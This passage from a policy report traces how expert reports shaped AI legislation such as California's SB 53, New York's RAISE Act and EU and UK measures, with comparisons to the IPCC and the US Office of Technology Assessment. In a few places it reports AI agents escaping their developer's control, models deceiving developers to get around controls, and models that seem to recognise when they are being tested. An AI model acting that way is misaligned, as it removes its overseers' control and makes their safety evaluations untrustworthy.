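*California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, noted that SB 53 adopted key elements of the experts' report and mirrored the New York bill. Both bills required developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. According to the California committee's comparison, the version New York's legislature passed was stricter in several ways. It would have required developers to report incidents within 72 hours, protected contractors as whistleblowers, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation of the transparency rules and $30 million for later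 ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul then tried to align the New York bill with California's law. San Francisco Public Press, citing City & State New York, reports that Hochul sent legislators a draft that replaced the bill's entire text with wording "taken nearly verbatim from California SB 53". OpenAI and Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had lobbied for the two laws to match. The bill's sponsors resisted and, according to the same article, kept stronger provisions on accountability and liability. Hochul signed the act in December 2025.

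A moderate report that helps one state pass a law can make it harder for another to pass a stricter one. If the California experts helped to produce SB 53, they may have had this effect in New York, perhaps without intending it. Companies that would have preferred no state law could call California's a reasonable compromise and use it to argue against a stricter one. Bommasani and colleagues had encouraged states to harmonise their rules so that developers would not face conflicting demands, but they had not suggested that every state adopt the weakest version.

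### The federal response

The Trump administration was trying to discourage state rules before SB 53 passed. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told federal agencies to limit AI-related funding for states whose regulations might make the money less effective. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) said it was unclear how this would affect California. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to sue to overturn state AI laws. In the order, he also threatened to withhold broadband funding from states that did not comply.

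An executive order alone cannot repeal a state law, so whether SB 53 survives depends on the courts and Congress. Congress did not pass the ten-year ban on state AI laws that it was considering when the experts published their report.

SB 53 allows for future federal rules. It does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the Office of Emergency Services may let developers follow a federal standard for reporting incidents instead of California's if the federal standard is roughly as strict or stricter. This reporting provision is very close to the experts' advice that states should leave room for federal action offering "a comparable degree of protection". It would not help much, however, if Congress banned state laws without creating a standard of its own.

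### The first year in force

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Anyone can read the safety frameworks and transparency reports, though developers may redact trade secrets and security details if they explain why. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to start publishing annual summaries of them until 2027, so throughout 2026 outsiders could not see what companies had reported to the state. The attorney general also does not have to start publishing annual summaries of whistleblower reports until 2027.

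The 2026 escape of OpenAI's agents, the subject of the UN Panel's first brief, shows how much the September amendments could matter. The Panel's account mentions no deaths or injuries, so only the last of SB 53's four kinds of incident, which concerns models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, seems likely to apply.

Even that is uncertain, because the final wording covers deception only if it happens "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", a condition missing from the July version. The developer makes that judgement first, when it decides whether to file a report. OpenAI could reasonably argue either way, since it contained the agents, but they behaved in just the way that worries people about more capable systems.

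OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly, so people did not depend on the state to learn of it. A more secretive company could decide that a similar event fell outside the definition and tell nobody. The state's first summary will combine and anonymise the reports, so it may not reveal whether OpenAI filed one.

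## What laws followed other expert reports on AI

California's governor asked for advice, and a state senator was waiting to use it. Few expert reports on AI have had both of these advantages, so the results of other reports help show whether SB 53 was typical. The first to consider is the International AI Safety Report, which more governments have worked on than any other neutral report.

### Citations of the International AI Safety Report

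The sponsors of New York's RAISE Act used the report as evidence of danger but took their remedies from other sources. In the New York State Senate's press release *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores cited the report's warning that near-future systems may bring "large-scale labour market impacts, AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks". Their statement was less tentative than the report, which noted that some experts thought such risks were decades away.

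Before the governor signed the bill, its sponsors had issued a similar New York State Senate release, *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*. They again drew on the International AI Safety Report to describe the dangers of AI. To argue that the bill was urgent, they quoted the California Report's warning that the chance to set up good governance "may not remain open indefinitely". They used the new European rules to show that a law like theirs was workable.

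Neither release explains where the bill's provisions came from. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* describes the bill that Bores introduced in March 2025 as inspired by SB 1047, which Scott Wiener wrote before even the interim edition of the international report came out. The New York bill's main duties therefore fail the timing test that SB 53's reporting duties passed.

The final version follows California's law closely. The amended act, as published by the New York State Senate, has the same definition of catastrophic risk and the same $500 million revenue threshold. But developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours instead of California's 15 days, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will receive the reports, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million each. California's Legislature credited its working group, but New York's findings in support of disclosure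 and incident reporting don't mention any expert report. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley.

The earliest AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, were announced before the International AI Safety Report was published, so the report can't be credited with them. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023, six months before the interim edition, and Canada announced funding for its own in April 2024. The report and the British institute both came out of the Bletchley summit.

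There is stronger evidence that the report influenced research. In 2025, Singapore's government brought scientists together to agree on priorities for AI safety. The resulting document, *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), openly builds on the report. Bengio helped to plan it, and Sören Mindermann, one of its writing coordinators, also worked on the report. It lists research problems, such as how to check that a system works as specified and how to monitor it in use. Governments can pay for that research, but the list doesn't require developers to do anything.

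US federal policy soon moved away from the report's concerns. Princeton University's *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety* notes that JD Vance's speech in Paris, a few weeks after the first edition, signalled a shift from AI safety to AI opportunity. The shift followed an election, and a summary of evidence was unlikely to prevent it.

### Why Britain still has no frontier AI law

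By early December 2026, Britain had not passed a law on frontier AI, although its AI Security Institute provides most of the neutral report's secretariat and its officials have read every draft. Britain should have been among the first to legislate if working closely with such a report led governments to do so.

In July 2024, the UK's new Labour government said in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for legislation, that it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, as Deniston, Edwards and Bond report in *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. The interim edition of the international report, published two months earlier, probably didn't prompt this plan, since Labour had already said in February 2024 that it would legally require AI companies to share the results of their safety tests.

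No bill appeared, and in February 2025 Britain declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, called these two developments "an apparent watering down of the UK's previous stance", in a statement quoted by the law firm Wiggin. The next King's Speech, in May 2026, did not mention a dedicated AI bill either. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) observed that the government had chosen to put its AI measures into laws for particular sectors.

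Ministers came closer to regulating in the autumn. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced on 12 October that the government would consider strengthening its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI risks, including AI systems that evade human oversight. The government would also look at how to identify and report near misses. A week later it tabled an amendment on AI cyber incidents, leaving the details to secondary legislation, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the amendment as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

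The announcement came three weeks after the UN Panel's brief on losing control of AI agents. The brief may have contributed to the decision, but the OpenAI incident that prompted the brief would probably have worried British ministers anyway. The amendment is also part of a cybersecurity bill, which is much narrower than a law on frontier models.

On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The committee pointed out that the AI Security Institute isn't a regulator. Companies let it test their models voluntarily, so it has no guarantee of seeing a model before release, hearing about incidents, or getting a company to act when they disagree about safety. The committee recommended new legal powers and a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm.

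Business secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a frontier AI law 18 days later, on 6 December. He told the BBC that Britain could lose access to the newest models if it legislated, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*. He also opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. Officials similarly feared that the AI Security Institute would lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

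Reynolds did not dispute that the risks exist. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying it is "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing them disappear. His argument is about Britain's weak bargaining position with American companies, so another edition of the International AI Safety Report would be unlikely to change his mind. The committee's recommendations did not change his mind. They were much more specific than anything in the California Report, but they came from backbench members of Parliament, and no minister had asked for them.

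### The European code of practice

In the European Union, experts wrote text with legal consequences for an existing law. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties are broad, so the European Commission appointed independent experts to work out the details in a code of practice.

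Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Bengio, who declines to recommend policy when he chairs neutral reports, led the working group on technical ways to reduce risk. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin quotes him and Nuria Oliver, another of the code's chairs, describing the code as the first time that "legal rules are turned into more detailed guidelines" for such models.

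In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs and vice-chairs called the code a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. A company that does not sign must still meet the Act's requirements and prove it some other way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signatories have less paperwork and more legal certainty. It also judges that the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. The European Commission notes that the chapter applies only to the small number of providers with the most advanced models.

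The clearest link between the code and the International AI Safety Report is that Bengio and vice-chair Daniel Privitera worked on both. They could easily have brought the report's findings into the code, but their involvement doesn't show that any clause came from those findings.

The contents and dates suggest that the report's contribution was modest. The four basic duties come from the Act, which EU negotiators had agreed in December 2023, before any edition of the report was published. The code tells signatories to assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. All four are in the report, but the Act's preamble had already mentioned weapons, cyberattacks, problems of human control and disinformation. The code also uses "systemic risk" as the Act does, to mean large-scale harm from the most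 capable models, while the 2025 report used the phrase for wider effects on society, such as job losses.

The report may have affected the code's more detailed guidance, such as which tests to trust, where the Act offered less help. Bengio and his colleagues published the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in November 2024 and finished the code the following July, so they were revising it when the first full edition of the report appeared in January 2025. But the same experts were reading the same research for both projects, so even a close match in the guidance could have come from that research rather than from the report.

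Regulation also influenced the report. In November 2025, Bengio's second Key Update counted at least 12 companies with frontier safety frameworks, more than twice as many as a year earlier. By then, companies had to publish or keep such a framework to comply with California's law or the European code. The neutral report was recording the spread of a practice that Bengio, its chair, had helped write into regulation.

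Experts can carry ideas between these projects without citing anything, so counting only citations misses much of this exchange. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report about putting SB 53 into practice, lists among its writers Scott Singer and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar from the California group, Stephen Clare from the International AI Safety Report, and Marta Ziosi, a vice-chair of the European code.

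### Nineteen recommendations in a defence act

Among the prescriptive reports, those of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) have one of the best records of leading to legislation. Congress created the commission in 2018 to recommend, in the words of NSCAI's *The Final Report*, ways to "comprehensively address the national security and defense needs of the United States". Its 15 members came from government, universities and industry, and included executives from Amazon, Google and Oracle.

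Lawmakers put 19 of the commission's recommendations into the defence authorization act for 2021, according to a former commission spokesperson cited in The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear*. ExecutiveGov (2021) gives the commission's own figure as "over 19". Both counts come from the commission's side, which had an interest in a high number and could decide what counted as a match. Neither source gives the total number of recommendations, so a success rate can't be calculated from these counts.

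The Batch also states that the commission's ideas were "enshrined in over 190 laws" in 2021 alone. That can't be right, because Congress passed fewer than 100 laws of any kind that year. The figure may refer to individual provisions, or to bills that never passed.

The 19 recommendations in the defence act came from documents the commission published before its best-known report. The act became law on 1 January 2021, and the commission published that final report in March. In NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations*, the members explained that holding back their ideas until the final report would miss Congress's 2020 deadlines for authorising and funding programmes, so they decided to publish recommendations every quarter as they became confident in them.

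This gave them an unusually good route into law. Congress passes a defence authorization act every year, and a small measure can become part of it without its own majority. Members of Congress and their staff also worked closely with the commission, according to NSCAI's *Final Report*.

The commission's staff expected cheap measures to do better than expensive ones. After the final report, executive director Yll Bajraktari told Defense Daily that the commission had about six months to see some of the "low-hanging fruit" carried out, and hoped the White House and Congress would take up the "big moves". GovCIO Media's *NSCAI Report* says the commission wanted billions of dollars of investment in AI. This was a forecast, not a count of what passed, but it is useful because the same experts made both kinds of proposal to the same Congress, so any difference in success could not be due to who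 commissioned the work.

The commission's subject also made its task easier than California's. It mostly asked the government to spend money, hire people and reorganise departments so that the United States would stay ahead of China. Companies had little reason to oppose this, and some could expect contracts from it. A law that makes the same companies report their failures meets stronger opposition.

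### The House task force and Gladstone AI

Congress's second large report on AI had less effect on the law. In February 2024, the leaders of both parties in the House of Representatives set up a task force of 24 members, led by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu. That December it published 66 findings and 89 recommendations. Its members were legislators themselves, so they did not need to find one willing to use their report.

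Still, Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI. Many of the task force's recommendations were cautious, asking Congress to support research, monitor a problem or study existing rules. The task force also reported two weeks before the end of the congressional term, when unfinished bills expire, and a month before a new president took office with different plans. By contrast, the NSCAI had timed its early reports for when Congress would be writing a bill.

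The Take It Down Act of May 2025 dealt with a subject the task force had discussed. It made it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI fakes. The task force's report can't have been the law's source, because the Senate had already approved a version of it on 3 December 2024, two weeks before the report came out.

The House went well beyond the task force's advice on state AI laws. The task force, made up of House members, had called the question of overriding those laws complex and proposed a study of existing regulation. In May 2025, the House passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate removed the ban.

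The Gladstone AI report, *Defense in Depth*, was much bolder. The State Department hired Gladstone, a small company, in late 2022 to assess the dangers of advanced AI. In March 2024, *Defense in Depth* proposed that Congress ban training models with more than a certain amount of computing power, and create a federal agency to set the limit. Developers of somewhat smaller models would need the agency's permission to train and release them. The report also recommended that the government consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights.

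Congress adopted none of these central proposals. Federal policy has since moved in nearly the opposite direction. In June 2026, Donald Trump signed an executive order that requests voluntary access to new models and, as Tanner and colleagues report, expressly disclaims mandatory licensing.

The State Department had paid for the research but did not endorse its conclusions, and it could not pass laws. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had proposed licensing for advanced AI in 2023, so licensing had some support in Congress, but far from a majority. The measures would also have been very expensive for developers, since a ban on larger models could have stopped their next product. Gladstone's advice was at least as specific as the NSCAI's, which suggests that specific advice isn't enough to produce a law.

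### The advisers who proposed the UN Panel

The UN's advisory body on AI achieved more, though it asked for institutions, not rules on companies. The advisers spent nearly a year looking for gaps in international discussions of AI and concluded that governments needed a shared scientific basis. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the UN Panel the "direct product" of the body's recommendation.

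*Governing AI for Humanity* made seven main recommendations. The General Assembly's resolution of August 2025 carried out two of them by setting up the Panel and the Global Dialogue. The others included a fund to help poorer countries gain access to AI. The fund would need much more money than the Panel, whose experts meet mostly online.

The final report appeared on 19 September 2024, three days before governments adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they promised to create both new bodies. Diplomats had been negotiating the compact for months, so it can hardly have been a response to the final report. But the advisers had already called for regular scientific assessments of AI in an interim report the previous December, which could have influenced the talks.

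Here a prescriptive report led to a Panel that is not allowed to prescribe policy. The advisers had left the job of turning evidence into policy to the separate Dialogue, which could end before the Panel does. The Panel's members have three-year terms, while Tanner and colleagues note that the Dialogue is currently due to meet only once more.

### Who asked, and who was ready to act

The table compares the prescriptive reports on the conditions that seem most likely to have mattered.

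| Report | Who asked for it | Who was ready to use it | What it proposed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Report | Governor Newsom | A senator with a bill already before the Legislature | General principles, cheap for the state | Major amendments after 22 days and a law after about three months |
| NSCAI's early recommendations | Congress | Committees writing the yearly defence act | Specific measures, many of them small | About 19 in the defence act for 2021 |
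| House task force | House leaders | Its own members | 89 recommendations, many for support or study | No general law on frontier AI |
| *Defense in Depth* | State Department | Two senators who already favoured licensing | Specific and very costly limits on developers | No law with its central measures |
| *Governing AI for Humanity* | UN Secretary-General | Diplomats negotiating the Global Digital Compact | Seven recommendations of varying cost | Two new bodies after about 11 months |
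| *Guardrails for growth* | The committee itself | No minister | Specific legal powers and duties | The business secretary rejected a frontier AI law after 18 days |

The successful reports all reached people who were already drafting something and needed content. They also included at least some measures that placed little burden on whoever had to approve them. The specificity of the advice seems to have mattered less, since general principles worked in California and detailed ones in the defence act.

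Six cases are too few to separate the effects of these conditions. For instance, *Defense in Depth* had both a weak connection to Congress and very costly proposals, and either could explain its failure. The British outcome is also undecided, because a minister's interview in December does not rule out a bill the following year.

### The selection problem

Prescriptive reports have led to more identifiable law than the International AI Safety Report has. This difference is not enough to show that experts who want a law should recommend one, because governments do not choose between the two kinds of report at random. A government that already intends to act has good reason to ask experts what it should do, while one that is undecided, or has to work with thirty others that disagree, is more likely to ask for a summary of the evidence.

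Suppose 20 governments ask for a report on AI. Ten have already decided to legislate and request recommendations, and nine of them pass a law. The other ten are undecided and request a neutral report, and two of them pass a law. Laws therefore follow 90% of the prescriptive reports and 20% of the neutral ones. Yet the same 11 governments might have passed laws if every panel had written the other kind of report, or no report at all. This is the selection problem, in which the choice of report depends on something that also affects the result.

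California fits this pattern well. In March 2025, before the governor's expert group had published even a draft of its advice, MultiState reported that people largely expected Wiener to add safety provisions to his bill once the group made its recommendations. Legislation was even more certain in Europe, where the AI Act was already in force when the experts started work.

Counting adopted recommendations makes the comparison even less fair. The NSCAI could search a statute for its recommendations and report finding 19, but Bengio and his colleagues made none. If their account of biological risks persuaded a hesitant New York legislator to vote for the RAISE Act, no one could tell from the text of the law.

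Selection can explain why California passed a law, but it explains the details less well, such as SB 53's three criteria for judging thresholds, which almost certainly came from the experts. Recommendations can affect what a law contains once a government has decided to legislate. The evidence for this is much better than the evidence that they make governments legislate.

An intention to act can also fade. Britain promised a law in 2024 and dropped it, and House leaders set up a task force whose advice Congress mostly left unused. Publicly asking for recommendations may help keep such an intention alive, because a politician who then ignores them looks foolish. Newsom would have found it awkward to veto a second bill that claimed to follow his own experts. Prescribing would then have an effect of its own, separate from selection, though it worked on Newsom partly because the advice was mild.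 A minister who commissions a neutral report doesn't face this pressure, because the report gives no advice.

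## Assessment first, recommendations second

A government can get its evidence and its advice from different experts. In climate policy, one international body has assessed the research for decades, while national advisers recommend what their own country should do. Other experts have tried to do something in between, by listing options or explaining which measure would suit which aim.

### How the climate panel produces a report

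Two UN agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Its members are governments. The scientists who write its reports assess published research and do no new research for the panel. They work in three groups, which cover the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and mitigation (mainly cutting emissions).

The IPCC's governing principles (1998) require reports to be "neutral with respect to policy", though authors may deal objectively with facts that bear on particular policies. They can estimate what a carbon tax would do, but they can't recommend one. Governments have negotiated over how to state this rule. In Berlin in April 2014, Saudi Arabia and China wanted the summary on mitigation to emphasise that it recommended no particular goals, while Switzerland, Tanzania and Norway thought this unnecessary. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary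 report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014), the governments agreed to say that the report assessed options without recommending any.

Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The IPCC's Bureau, a group of climate experts elected by the governments, then selects from the nominees. For the seventh assessment, now under way, the Bureau chose 664 experts from 3,771 nominees, according to the IPCC. Those chosen come from 111 countries, and just over half are from developing countries or economies in transition.

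Governments approve the outline of each IPCC report before the authors start. De Pryck notes in *Governmental Approval* that some have opposed terms such as "fossil fuel" even at this stage. The authors then draft the chapters on their own, send them through two rounds of outside review and answer every comment. The 2014 mitigation report drew more than 38,000 comments.

In the last step, governments accept the chapters as a whole, without negotiating the wording, but approve the summary for policymakers line by line. They do this in a session with the authors that usually takes a week, and the IPCC (2024) says that line-by-line approval makes the statements clearer and more direct. When delegates can't agree on a sentence, they move to a smaller meeting with the authors. They may come back with a compromise, a footnote recording the disagreement, or a decision to delete the sentence.

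### What approval gains and what it costs

Government approval is useful mainly because a government will find it awkward to dispute a sentence in climate negotiations after approving it, and campaigners have used the approved summaries as evidence in court. De Pryck, who observed the climate panel's sessions from 2014 to 2022, also thinks most government comments improve the text. Neither the International AI Safety Report nor the UN Panel on AI has these advantages, because no government has approved any text from either.

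A government can approve a report without supporting all its findings. After governments approved the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming, the United States said formally that its approval did not mean it endorsed everything in the report. At the next UN climate conference, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a text that would have "welcomed" the report.

The best-documented loss of content happened in Berlin in 2014. The economist Robert Stavins shared responsibility for the chapter on international cooperation and had drafted the matching section of the summary. He described what happened in a letter that he later published in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (Stavins, 2014). Delegates reached his section at about ten o'clock on the last Friday night and would not discuss it in the full session. A smaller group had two hours to find acceptable wording.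 It deleted almost 75% of the text, including nearly all the explanations and examples, and the full session approved the rest at about three in the morning.

Stavins blamed the structure of the approval process rather than the delegates. Many delegates also represented their countries in the UN climate negotiations, so he was asking them to approve a critical account of agreements that they or their colleagues had made. One country's objection could stop the process, and in several cases one or two countries got an example or a sentence removed.

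The working group's three co-chairs confirmed the deletions in their reply, the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2* (2014), but pointed out that the authors had agreed to the final text and that the full chapter was untouched. Both points are true, but the authors' agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds. According to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, Stavins later said he gave in because refusing would have brought down the whole summary. And few ministers will check the 33-page summary against the full report, which is more than 2,000 pages long.

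Authors sometimes win these arguments. In the same assessment, delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from another summary, but backed down after the authors threatened to resign. Chris Field, another senior IPCC scientist, insisted that the approved text he worked on was fully consistent with the science, but admitted that some sentences had so many qualifications added that they looked like Christmas trees.

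Approval sessions take only a week or two. More serious delays arise because governments must also agree on the panel's timetable. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that in October 2026 they failed, for the sixth meeting in a row, to decide when the seventh assessment should appear. One group of countries wants all three volumes in time for the UN's 2028 review of climate action. Others, including India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia, want at least one to come later. *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) reports their objection that the faster schedule would leave authors less than three years and make the science follow a political calendar.

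On 4 December, governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable until March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). A dispute like this would damage an assessment of AI much more, because such an assessment can go out of date within months.

### From a global finding to a British law

The IPCC's report on 1.5°C of warming shows how a neutral assessment can lead to a law when another body gives the advice. The countries that adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015 had asked the panel what it would take to limit warming to that level. In the report, published on 8 October 2018, the panel found that the world's net carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% between 2010 and 2030 and reach zero around 2050 in scenarios that meet the limit with little or no overshoot. The panel did not say that governments should adopt the limit,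 or how much any one country should cut.

A week later, on 15 October, the British, Scottish and Welsh governments asked the Climate Change Committee what the finding meant for their targets. Parliament had created this independent committee in the Climate Change Act 2008 to recommend targets and report on progress. At the time, the Act required Britain's emissions in 2050 to be at least 80% below their 1990 level.

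The committee answered on 2 May 2019. It recommended that the UK cut its net emissions of all greenhouse gases to zero by 2050, that Scotland do so by 2045, and that Wales cut its emissions by 95% by 2050. It estimated the yearly cost at 1–2% of GDP in 2050, about what Parliament had accepted for the old target. On 12 June, the government put an order before Parliament to raise the target from an 80% cut to a 100% cut. The House of Commons approved it without a vote, and it took effect on 27 June, less than nine months after the IPCC published its report.

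The committee had to make several judgements that the IPCC's rules would have forbidden. It decided that a rich country with large past emissions should move faster than the world as a whole, and that the cost was worth paying. Ministers then decided to keep the option of buying carbon credits from abroad, although the committee had advised against using them to meet the target.

The IPCC report was not the only reason for the law. Ministers had announced in April 2018, six months before the report came out, that they would ask for this advice. Large climate protests took place in London in the spring of 2019, and Theresa May was about to leave office and had reason to want a legacy. The report's influence is clearer in the content of the law, because the committee used the report's scenarios to choose the date.

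### Why California's sequence is different

The International AI Safety Report, the California Report and SB 53 look like the same three steps.

| Step | British climate law | California's AI law |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral assessment | 8 October 2018 | January 2025 (first full edition) |
| Government asks for advice | 15 October 2018 | September 2024 |
| Advisers recommend | 2 May 2019 | 17 June 2025 (draft on 18 March) |
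| Law | In force on 27 June 2019 | Signed on 29 September 2025 |

British ministers asked for advice about a particular finding, whereas Newsom asked for advice after vetoing a bill, four months before the first full edition of the neutral report was published. The California group used that edition for its account of the risks, but would have written a report even without it.

The climate panel also gave its readers a figure, "net zero around 2050", which a committee can turn into a national target with some arithmetic and a judgment about fairness. The International AI Safety Report contains no comparable figure, such as a level of capability above which a model is too dangerous to release, because researchers don't know one. California's experts therefore had to argue from incomplete evidence that companies should disclose more, which is a larger step and easier to dispute.

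British law made the last step easier too. Ministers could amend the target with a short order, but they had to get the committee's advice first and explain any departure from it. California's working group was temporary, and nobody had to respond to it. Wiener needed a new statute, and he negotiated much of it with the companies it would regulate.

A weakness of both sequences is that the advisers were not fully independent of the assessment. Piers Forster, a lead author of the 1.5°C report, sat on the Climate Change Committee when it recommended net zero, and Bengio reviewed the California draft.

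### Options without a choice

The US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, after disputes over supersonic airliners and missile defence in which members had struggled to check what the government's experts told them. The office produced about 750 reports. A typical one explained a technology and set out several options for Congress, with the likely results of each, but did not recommend one.

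The office had practical reasons for stopping there. Its governing board had six Democrats and six Republicans, and its work came from committees that often disagreed. Almost any recommendation would have annoyed some of the people who funded the office.

The political scientist Bruce Bimber's 1996 book *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* centres on the idea that the OTA's neutrality was a strategy for survival and did not depend on its staff having no opinions. Bimber argues that experts who work for a president do well by sharing the president's aims, but the OTA worked for hundreds of members of Congress from two parties, so it did best by not committing itself to any of them. It had learned this early, when some Republicans suspected it of serving Senator Edward Kennedy, the first chairman of its board.

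Bimber's argument fits the AI reports well. The International AI Safety Report answers to about 30 governments and the UN Panel to nearly 200, and neither makes recommendations. California's experts, who worked for one governor, did make them. If Bimber is right, how many governments the experts answer to explains these choices better than any theory about facts and values.

The office made enemies despite its neutrality. In 1984, it published a paper by the physicist Ashton Carter, who concluded that a near-perfect defence against nuclear missiles was too unlikely to base policy on. This was a finding about technology, but it undercut Ronald Reagan's plans, and Pentagon officials wanted the paper withdrawn.

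Neutrality did not save the OTA. Republicans, who had promised to cut Congress's own spending, won both houses in 1994. The office cost about $22 million a year, which was tiny in the federal budget but noticeable in Congress's. Amo Houghton, a Republican, led an attempt to rescue it, but it closed in September 1995. Many members respected its work, but few needed it enough to fight for it. Its studies often took more than a year, and its lists of options rarely gave members a victory they could credit to the office.

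The office's closure alone doesn't show that it would have done better by making recommendations. It survived six years of a Republican Senate in the 1980s, and might not have lasted that long if it had told Congress what to do. Its history does suggest that a neutral body can lose its funding even if no one has stopped trusting it.

### Conditional advice and maps of pathways

An options report leaves readers to work out which option suits their aims. Experts can do this for them by giving conditional advice of the form "if the aim is X, then do Y". For example, if a government wants to hear about every serious AI incident within a day, it should make reporting mandatory, because companies can delay or skip a voluntary report. A minister who doesn't share that aim can agree with the advice without acting on it.

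Phrasing a recommendation as "if you want X, do Y" works only if Y is the best way to achieve X and X is an aim that people might reasonably reject. "If we want to avoid a catastrophe, we must license AI developers" is conditional only in grammar, since nobody will say they want the catastrophe. An honest version would include a drawback of licensing, such as slower access to useful models, and let readers decide how much of it they would accept.

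Ottmar Edenhofer and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch found a deeper problem with fixed aims. Edenhofer, one of the co-chairs who answered Stavins, had told the Berlin delegates that scientists were mapmakers and policymakers were navigators. In their 2015 article *Cartography of pathways*, he and Kowarsch turned this comparison into a proposal for how to write assessments.

They drew on the philosopher John Dewey, who thought that people can't judge a goal properly until they know what reaching it involves. Suppose a government chooses a strict limit on warming and then learns that the cheapest way to meet it would cover a lot of farmland with energy crops and raise food prices. It might pick a more expensive route or decide that the limit was too strict. Advice that begins "if the aim is X" can't help with the second possibility, because it treats X as settled.

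Edenhofer and Kowarsch therefore want assessors to map several pathways, each combining a goal with the means of reaching it. The assessors would begin with the goals and values that people disagree about. They would then work out the consequences of each pathway, including side effects, and publish the value judgements built into it. Public debate might change the goals, and experience with real policies would show where the map was wrong, so the assessors would have to keep redrawing it.

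This would tell governments much more than a list of findings does, but somebody still has to decide which pathways to include. That decision can affect policy, as it did when IPCC scenarios included BECCS, a largely untested technology, and governments came to treat it as a serious option. A good map also needs frank accounts of how earlier policies worked, but governments cut such accounts from Stavins's section.

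### A map for pre-release testing

Testing AI models before release is a suitable case because people disagree about both its purpose and method. The table outlines four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Suits a government that mainly wants | Likely consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Developers run their own tests and publish the results | More public information at little public cost | Fast and cheap, but developers choose the tests |
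| A state institute tests models by agreement | Early knowledge of new models without a new law | The state gains expertise, but a company can refuse or share a model too late |
| The law requires independent tests, but the state cannot block a release | A warning about every covered model | Higher costs for developers, and officials may learn of a danger they can't stop |
| The law forbids release until a model passes | As few dangerous releases as possible | Delays for safe models, and some companies may release elsewhere first |

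The conditional advice follows from the middle column. A minister who fears losing access to American models, as Jonathan Reynolds does in Britain, would choose the second arrangement, while one who thinks a single bad release could be irreversible would choose the fourth.

A hypothetical example shows why either minister might reconsider. Suppose that developers plan to release 200 models, of which 10 are dangerous. A test catches 9 of the 10 but also wrongly fails 19 of the 190 safe ones. Under the fourth arrangement, the state would block 28 models, about two-thirds of them safe. This is worthwhile only if one dangerous release does more harm than holding back about two safe models. A minister who had wanted no dangerous releases would also learn that the test misses one, and might decide to spend some of the money on preparing for accidents.

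Real assessors couldn't fill in these numbers yet. Jackson and colleagues found that current analyses of catastrophic AI risk are hard to use for comparing policy options. The tests are also becoming less reliable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models show signs of knowing when they are being tested, which makes good results harder to trust. A map could still show which arrangements depend most on accurate tests. The fourth depends on them heavily, while the second can be useful even with poor tests, because officials learn about the models by trying to test them.

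### Recommending research but not regulation

The Singapore Consensus limits its recommendations to what scientists should study and leaves regulation alone. The first edition came out of a one-day conference in April 2025 with over 100 participants from 11 countries. A planning committee sent the participants a draft and revised it after several rounds of comments, keeping the points on which participants broadly agreed. Song and colleagues excluded research on AI policy and wrote that technical solutions were "necessary" but "not sufficient" for safety.

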